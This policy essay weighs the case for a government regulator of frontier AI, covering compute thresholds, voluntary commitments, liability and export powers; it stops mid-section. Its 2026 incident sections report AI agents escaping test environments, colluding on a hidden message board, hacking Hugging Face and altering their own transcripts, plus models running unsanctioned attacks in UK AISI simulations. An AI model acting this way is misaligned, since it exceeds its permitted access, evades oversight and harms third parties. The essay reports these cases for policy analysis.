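# A Government Regulator for Frontier AI: The Case, the Options and the Objections

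## What frontier AI is and what a regulator would do

Frontier AI regulation is the part of AI policy that deals with the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The central proposal is that these companies should answer to a public authority with legal powers over them, as airlines, banks and drug makers already do. By late 2026 governments had adopted parts of this proposal. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the European Union places extra duties on developers of models above a certain size. The US federal government tests models if their developers agree. People still disagree about whether any government should go further, and how far.

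### Drawing the line

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most definitions start from the foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A program that only designs toxic molecules is therefore not a frontier model, however dangerous it may be, and other laws have to deal with it.

Frontier AI is awkward to define in law because the frontier keeps moving. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no single agreed definition. It cites the one in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. That is good enough for a pledge, but a statute needs a threshold that a company can identify before crossing it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and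 colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

Legislators have mostly settled on training computation as a stand-in for capability. For example, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations,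 and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS.

Anderljung and colleagues point out that a compute threshold is simple and objective, that developers can tell before training begins whether they will cross it, and that anyone able to pay for so much computation can probably pay for compliance too. They estimate the computing cost of a 10^26 run at around $100 million or more at 2023 prices. Only a few companies can manage such runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so the burden on the wider industry stays low.

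That last advantage fades if the compute threshold stays fixed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its median projection was about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with a 2030 range of 61 to 528 depending on investment. A rule written for a handful of models would then cover hundreds, many of them well behind the frontier.

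The same compute threshold can also miss capable models. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, and some of the gain now comes after training, when a model spends longer reasoning about a question or works with tools and memory. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates this with a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass, but might need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers and reasons at length. None of the threshold regimes that Ansari compares attaches any duty to the computation a model uses when answering. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) raises a similar worry for a different reason. In its theoretical model, diminishing returns to scale shrink the lead of very large models until actors with modest budgets can get close to frontier capability.

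These two faults require opposite corrections, and current legislation addresses only part of the problem. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses the same 10^26 threshold. It would let a new Commerce Department official raise the threshold by rule, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which mentions no power to lower it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

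The alternative is to define the frontier by what a model can do. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, covers a model, or a system combining several, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on dangerous tasks (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, these are tasks that pose serious risks to national security, economic security, or public health and safety, and a new board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests. Because this definition is based on dangerous capabilities, it can cover a small model that turns out to be highly capable, or a combination of modest ones.

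Its weakness is that nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, and Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to predict from a training plan whether dangerous capabilities would appear. A developer could therefore spend a fortune before learning that the law applied to it. The words "could be modified" add to the uncertainty, since further training can give a general model skills it lacked at first. A developer may also be unable to run the test itself. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary federal reviews (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) relies on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model counts.

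The most workable arrangement probably uses both training compute and test results. Ansari considers compute a useful first screen but not enough to support a whole regime. On that view, a regulator would use compute to decide which developers must test their models, then use the test results to decide what else those developers must do.

### What makes a body a regulator

A regulator is a public body with legal powers to compel compliance. It can usually demand information, set binding rules, carry out inspections, penalise breaches and, in the most serious cases, forbid an activity. For example, US law requires listed companies to file quarterly and annual reports, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar individuals from serving as directors of such companies. It can also revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its shares.

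Several bodies that work on AI safety have no such powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, examines models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No statute requires developers to sign these agreements. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation for early access. It can report a danger but cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

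NIST, a standards body, publishes a risk management framework for AI that organisations may follow or ignore. Standards gain force when a law refers to them. In the EU's approach to product safety, adopted in the 1980s, for example, legislation sets the general requirement and technical standards spell out what a phrase such as "sufficiently robust" means in practice.

A company's own safety team may know a model better than any outsider, and it may persuade management to delay a release. But management can overrule the team, and the public has no say.

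A law can impose binding duties without creating a full regulator. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Violations carry civil penalties. But the office cannot enter a developer's premises, test a model or keep one off the market.

### The ladder of powers

Proposals for a frontier AI regulator differ mainly in how much power they would confer. The table sets out four levels.

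| Power | What the authority can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Require safety plans, registration and notice of incidents | SB 53: report a critical safety incident within 15 days |
| Testing and audit | Examine a model, or have an outside body check the developer | Secure AI Act: National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release |
| Licensing | Withhold permission to train or release a model until the developer meets set conditions | Approval of new drugs before sale |
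| Emergency stop | Order a developer to suspend or restrict a model | FRONTIER Act: orders against "imminent catastrophic risk" |

Each step up requires the regulator to know more and makes its mistakes more harmful. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, but a regulator that misjudges a licence application either keeps a useful product from everyone or gives official approval to a dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues therefore reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

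A government need not adopt these powers in order of strictness. The Secure AI Act would require developers to submit their models for testing, but they would not have to follow the agency's advice or get its consent before release. The FRONTIER Act combines reports, audits and emergency orders but does not generally require approval before release. An emergency stop is milder than licensing in that the developer may proceed until the government finds a reason to intervene, but harsher in that people may already depend on the model by then.

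### Where the proposal came from

The idea of a licensing agency reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, specific safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). One test he suggested would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for far more powerful future systems and that the models available at the time did not need it.

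The other witnesses disagreed about whether a new agency was needed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's, and a monitoring agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. When Senator Chris Coons objected that those agencies lacked resources and many of the statutory powers they needed, Montgomery agreed. The main division is still between people who want a new regulator and people who would strengthen the existing ones.

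Altman's position had shifted by May 2025, when he told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest early statement of the case two months after the 2023 hearing. The paper's 24 authors came from universities and think tanks as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they noted on the first page that not every author endorsed every claim. They argued that three problems set frontier models apart from other software.

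The paper calls one of these the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers reply that the jumps appear only because the tests use all-or-nothing scoring. The paper's response is that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, as when a car either crashes or does not. Users also discover new abilities after release, so testing beforehand cannot be exhaustive.

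The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control how a released model behaves or what people do with it. Users find wordings that get around a model's refusals. Whether an output is harmful also often depends on context the developer never sees. An advertiser and a propagandist, for example, may use the same persuasive text.

On proliferation, the paper notes that running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week users had posted the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites. A regulator that acts only after such a leak can do little to control who uses the model.

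The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation in response to these problems: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance. For compliance, it considered voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with the power to fine, and licensing. It concluded that self-regulation alone would probably be inadequate. It also acknowledged that its proposal could lead to rules that become fixed too early, favour established firms, or give governments a power they might abuse.

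### The argument in steps

Stripped to its structure, the case for a regulator runs as follows.

1. Frontier models create risks of severe harm, and much of that harm would fall on people who neither build nor buy them.
2. The voluntary practice of the companies will not contain those risks.
3. Existing law will not contain them either.
4. A specialised public body with legal powers can do better, at a cost worth paying.
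5. Governments should therefore establish such a body.

SB 53 makes the first premise concrete by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Most victims would have no dealings with the developer, so it has too little commercial reason to guard against such an incident.

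In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that no deployed model yet had capabilities of this order. The premise no longer depends on forecasts alone, and the most visible new evidence is in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, that event led to the White House's new interest in reviewing models before release. The net harm is harder to estimate than the capability, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws first.

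The sections below test the other premises in turn, beginning with voluntary practice. Even if premises 2 and 3 are both true, the conclusion could still fail, because a gap in protection does not prove that a new agency would fill it. Premise 4 has to establish that, and it may be true of some powers and false of others. Someone can consistently accept it for incident reports, which cost little and mainly provide information, and reject it for licensing.

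## Whether voluntary company practice is enough

The case for a regulator depends on the claim that frontier developers will not contain the risks of their models voluntarily. Developers already test models before release, let outside evaluators examine them and sometimes withhold a model, all without a law requiring it. It is uncertain whether they will continue when doing so becomes expensive, and whether outsiders could tell if they stopped.

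### The argument from incentives

Voluntary practice may fall short even if no company is reckless, because most of the harm would fall on third parties. A developer deciding on a safeguard compares its cost with the losses the company would avoid, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million, save it $20 million in expected losses and save everyone else $500 million. The testing would be worthwhile overall but would leave the developer $30 million worse off. Limited liability weakens the incentive further, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested. No company could pay compensation for harm on the scale of the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors about (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

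Competition makes it riskier for a developer to be cautious. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". A developer that spends two months on safety work may therefore lose its lead, along with some customers and researchers.

The table shows the race in its simplest form, with illustrative numbers. Two developers each decide whether to delay a model for safety work, and each cell shows how well they do, with developer A's result first.

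| | B delays | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by delaying. If B goes ahead, A gets 2 by going ahead and 1 by delaying. A therefore goes ahead whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed.

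An outside authority can change the result by penalizing companies that go ahead. Going ahead gains a company one extra point whatever its rival does, so delay is the better choice if the expected penalty is more than one point. If the authority catches only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed four points.

The developers might also reach the better outcome without any authority. They compete repeatedly, so each can threaten to race in every later round if the other races now. With these numbers, the threat is enough if each developer values the next round at least half as much as the current one. But the threat works only if each can see whether the other has delayed, and it fails if a developer believes that winning once would end the race for good. Every additional competitor, including those in China, makes mutual delay harder to sustain.

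The table may also have the payoffs wrong. If carelessness hurt a developer enough, through accidents in its own systems or lost customers, it would do better by being careful and there would be no dilemma.

The argument has two further premises. The first is that most of the evidence about a model's dangers comes from training runs, internal tests and near misses on the developer's own computers, so outsiders learn what the developer decides to tell them. The second is that the developer writes the safety framework, runs the tests and judges whether the results are good enough, and it earns more if they are. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This one newspaper report describes the conflict of interest to be expected when developers judge their own tests, but it does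 not prove that heeding the warnings would have prevented the attacks.

Finally, a company can withdraw a promise or rewrite its own rules when following them would hurt its business, which is when they matter most. A change of management or a rival's launch might prompt this. Good conduct then depends on who runs the company and how close its competitors are, neither of which the public can control.

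### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies, on the same day, to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

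- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team to check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
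- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them whether or not that happens.

This is a sensible design for managing risk inside a company. Banks use a similar one, with separate staff to run controls, check them and audit them. But a bank also has a public supervisor who can read the auditors' findings and order changes, whereas under the accord oversight ends at the company's own board. The accord's provisions are worded throughout as things companies "should" do, with no penalty, no enforcer and no duty to publish audits. A signatory could commission a very narrow audit without breaking any rule, and the public might never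 find out.

Trump told reporters that the industry accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, and the vice president spoke in favor of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reports. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

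The accord could still do some good. Directors who receive a written warning from an auditor will find it hard to claim later that they did not know. Investors and journalists can ask each signatory who its auditor is. But the accord's reach is limited. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed an earlier White House pledge, are not among the six signatories, and neither is any Chinese developer.

Secrecy also weakens the government's own voluntary arrangements, because outsiders cannot judge whether a company has met the terms of a review if those terms are secret. On 9 September a group of AI policy advocates objected to a confidential process in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), and asked Trump to publish the framework that federal agencies use to review frontier models under the June executive order.

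### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord is too new to judge by its results, but it follows eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on capabilities and safety.

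Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for public evidence dated up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

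The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, and Apple came last with 13.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 for the other ten companies.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none received full marks. The paper gives the average score for that commitment as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes. Some of the low scorers do not develop many models of their own, so the commitment hardly suited them. The gap is still one of the most serious, because a thief who copies a frontier model's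 weights can remove its safeguards.

These figures measure what companies documented, which may differ from what they did. Companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they may have good reason to keep their security arrangements private. A company can therefore score zero on a commitment it kept because it published nothing about it. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also credited a company for a helpful step even when its other conduct worked against the commitment. They could not tell whether the commitments had led companies to change anything.

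More than a year after most companies had signed the White House commitments, careful researchers with full access to the public record could not establish whether many of the promises had been kept. That uncertainty is itself evidence about how well voluntary promises work. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and much of the wording was too vague to test. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, better matched to each company's business, with a public report after about six months. The 2026 accord is more specific than the 2023 text about who inside a company should check what, but it does not call for such a report.

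At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The 2023 commitments included no such promise to stop. Each company still sets its own thresholds, however, and decides whether its model has crossed one. The scores for the 2023 commitments are weak evidence of how well companies have kept this later promise, because the two sets of commitments cover different things.

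### The record of 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and data. No one had directed them to do so. An independent review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of those then took part in the attack, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the reviewers examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

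OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows how slowly the warning spread. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the team's finding was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the attack to its own agents the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

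The incident supports two of the premises. The victim was a third party, and the developer had the evidence for nearly two months before anyone there understood it. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check just before release would have missed it.

The incident is weaker evidence that a regulator would have done better. An inspector who relied on reports from OpenAI's leaders in June would have known no more than they did. Even the raw records may be incomplete, since the agents had found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. The tests also ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, so the incident does not show how those products behave. The reported damage was far below what SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

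Other companies have had problems similar to OpenAI's. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered third-party systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. Intrusions during 2026 also reached government systems, including US government sites and an Australian Medicare data portal. These cases show that models can put public bodies at risk even when those bodies had no part in developing them. Incidents that developers prevent by stopping an agent in time rarely become news, so the cases do not show how often that happens.

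Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allow a fairer comparison between models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it cybersecurity tasks in which all computer systems and consequences were simulated. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), in 29.2 per cent of runs the model carried out a full attack on a simulated open-source software project outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

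On this measure, the newer and more capable model behaved worse, which counts against the hope that a developer's ordinary progress will solve the problem. But the rate describes the model's behaviour with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. AISI did this to see what the model would attempt without them, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains. The model may also have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it.

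Instructions also mattered a great deal. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A developer or customer can therefore easily remove much of the danger, but not all of it.

Government testers make mistakes too. In July an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' filters off. No harm resulted, but a government body needs the same containment that people ask of companies.

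### Disclosure and restraint

The companies themselves published much of this record. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. It then released a technical report, called the incident a "warning shot", and allowed METR and Redwood to publish their own findings. It also locked away the weights of the model responsible and delayed its frontier training runs. SB 53 already requires large developers to notify California of critical safety incidents, which may have had some influence, but a detailed public account goes well beyond a notice to a state agency. OpenAI would probably have said less if it cared only about its image.

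OpenAI later went further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) it reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Few legislatures could have acted within days. But OpenAI itself decided the timing and scope of the pause, which did not extend to its commercial plans. On 29 September, during the pause, it presented a range of products intended to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu.

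Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence for the voluntary approach, because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for internal capabilities research. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

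In the terms of the payoff table, Anthropic delayed without any guarantee that its rivals would too. Interpreted strictly, the incentive argument implies that this should not happen. So the argument cannot hold for every company, and its defenders have to make the weaker claim that such restraint will be too rare, too short or too easily reversed.

The best available estimate supports the weaker claim. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. One plausible reason is that other developers keep working during the delay, and smaller experiments continue even at the company that has paused.

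The estimate comes from a model with debatable assumptions, and the group that built it has its own view on slowing AI development. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. The estimate also measures only one possible effect of a delay, which is how much it slows the industry as a whole. Anthropic wanted time to make its own model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks may be enough for some of that work even if the industry hardly slows down.

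A single company can therefore reduce the risk from its own models, at some disadvantage to itself, but it has little power over the pace of the field. It could gain that power only through a rule or agreement that binds its competitors. Amodei seems to accept this. He writes that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and part of his essay proposes principles for legislation.

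### Reputation, customers and insurers

Self-interest can make companies careful if carelessness would hurt them enough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument at the signing of the accord: "Safety is how trust is earned." A developer worth more than a trillion dollars has a great deal to lose from a scandal, and in the payoff table an expected loss of trust worth only a little more than one point would make delay the better choice.

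The 2023 scores suggest that reputational pressure works best on conduct that outsiders can see. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities are what companies sell. Only Anthropic documented a programme to detect insider threats, which buyers seldom ask about. The most prominent developers scored highest overall, which may be due to public attention or to larger budgets and safety teams.

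Investors have not been a strong check so far. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion on 29 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. The valuation might have been higher without the attack, but investors were still interested. Altman said that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that even he does not expect the stock market to encourage caution.

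Customers have more direct power. A bank or government department can insist on security tests, audit rights and prompt notice of failures before it signs a contract. But those terms protect the customer from the product it buys and do not protect others. The Hugging Face attack came from a research model that nobody had bought, and OpenAI's customers lost no data or service, so they had little reason to leave.

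Insurers come closest to doing a regulator's work. They can inspect a company, demand precautions and charge more if it refuses. But to set a price they need a history of claims, and frontier AI hardly has one. They also need policyholders not to all suffer losses at once, and a single failure in a widely used model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability. Insurance also depends on the courts, because a developer that does not expect to pay for the harm its models cause has little reason to buy cover. If it doesn't buy cover, no insurer will inspect it.

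## Whether existing law and executive powers are enough

US law already applies to frontier developers. People injured by a model can sue, federal agencies police many of the ways customers use it, and the president can restrict exports on national security grounds. If these tools work well enough, a new regulator would add cost and little protection. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force a frontier model off the market, which provides some evidence of how such powers work in practice.

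### Lawsuits after harm

Liability law makes whoever wrongfully causes an injury pay for it. In a negligence case against a developer, the victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused a loss. Under strict liability, which courts apply to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, the victim does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the defect or activity caused the loss. Courts are still working out when a general-purpose model counts as a product.

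The attraction of relying on liability law is that a developer needs no permission to release a model but still has a reason to prevent accidents if it expects to pay for them. Lawsuits can also expose facts that an official would not have known to ask for, because each side must hand over relevant documents.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued on 8 May for liability instead of the system of government approval that the White House was then considering. Lyons writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lyons argued that a drug's risks are measurable because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model responds to an almost unlimited range of inputs in ways that even its developer cannot fully predict. In Lyons's view, a government certificate would therefore give false reassurance. Lyons also argued that companies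 know their own models best and have commercial reasons to police themselves, and that lawsuits over actual injuries would show which designs and uses cause harm, from which industry standards could develop. Lyons accepted that this would be slower and messier than licensing, but expected it to adapt better.

Lyons's main example is Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April, without a government mandate, after its own tests revealed the danger. The example shows that self-policing can work, but it is little evidence about lawsuits, since nobody had been hurt. Lyons's point about unpredictability also counts against liability. Negligence depends on what a careful developer could have foreseen, so victims of an unforeseeable failure might have no claim. Strict liability would give them one, but developers still couldn't estimate the danger and budget for it.

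Very large harms create a further problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer's expected bill is roughly the chance of the harm, times the chance that victims win in court, times the damage or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $2 billion a year. If the developer has $200 billion and victims have a 1 in 4 chance of winning, its expected bill is only $50 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $50 million a year on prevention, when the expected harm would justify 40 times as much. Courts sometimes award punitive damages to make up for wrongs that go unpunished, but these cannot help once the damage exceeds the company's assets.

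Victims may also struggle to prove what caused their harm. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the developer can blame the criminal and argue that other models would have given the same help. The break-in at Hugging Face is a much easier case because the victim and culprit are known, but even then, outsiders learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible because OpenAI traced the attack and announced it.

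Liability therefore works best for harms that are fairly common, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for. It can also operate alongside a regulator. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity from lawsuits. Insurance does not remove the limits of liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, describe it as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement.

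### Agencies that govern uses

Sector agencies regulate what a product does, whatever technology it uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some diagnostic software, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls of unsafe vehicles. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted to build on this system in 2023. Its defenders say the danger of an error depends on where it occurs. A mistake that is harmless in a video game can kill a patient, and they expect a health regulator to understand patients better than an AI agency would.

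The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers some of the gaps between sector regulators, since it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities and then skipped the tests, the FTC might treat the statement as deception. This would give some legal force to companies' published voluntary promises. But a company can avoid the risk by promising less, and the FTC can usually fine a company only after it has broken an earlier order or a specific rule.

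The main gap is that these agencies' powers apply only once a model is put to a particular use. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model, the FDA can ask for evidence that the tool reads scans accurately, but it has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could break into the hospital's network. No other agency is required to check that before the model is released. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had no customers, so it belonged to no sector that these agencies oversee.

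Criminal law addresses some of the remaining cases. The June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution works when a hacker controls the model, but much less well when AI agents break in without anyone telling them to, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent.

Agencies also need staff who can examine a frontier model, and most people with that skill work for the developers. Tech Policy Press raised this objection to the White House's vetting plans, arguing that there is no real enforcement if the only capable auditors work for the regulated companies. The government's main group of specialists is at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which has no power to demand a model. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period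 in which developers released six models, and leaves open whether CAISI could have reviewed that many. A staff shortage does not by itself justify a new agency, because Congress could fund CAISI properly and a new agency would have to recruit from the same small group.

### Emergency and export powers

A president can act against a company within days, but needs a legal basis, usually in a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, that made developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When the White House was considering compulsory vetting in May 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wrote that it was unclear what authority would allow it.

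Export controls turned out to be the available tool. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad. It can do this by private letter, without first publishing a rule. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A developer may therefore need a licence to let one of its own foreign engineers keep working on a model.

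The government can use these powers quickly, but they are poorly suited to the risks of frontier AI. American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign criminals can, and a licence requirement does not stop AI agents from escaping a test environment. Companies also have little protection against mistaken decisions, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies in court.

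### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from the public brought these questions to the White House. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a small coalition, including Amazon and Google, so that its members could strengthen their defences first.

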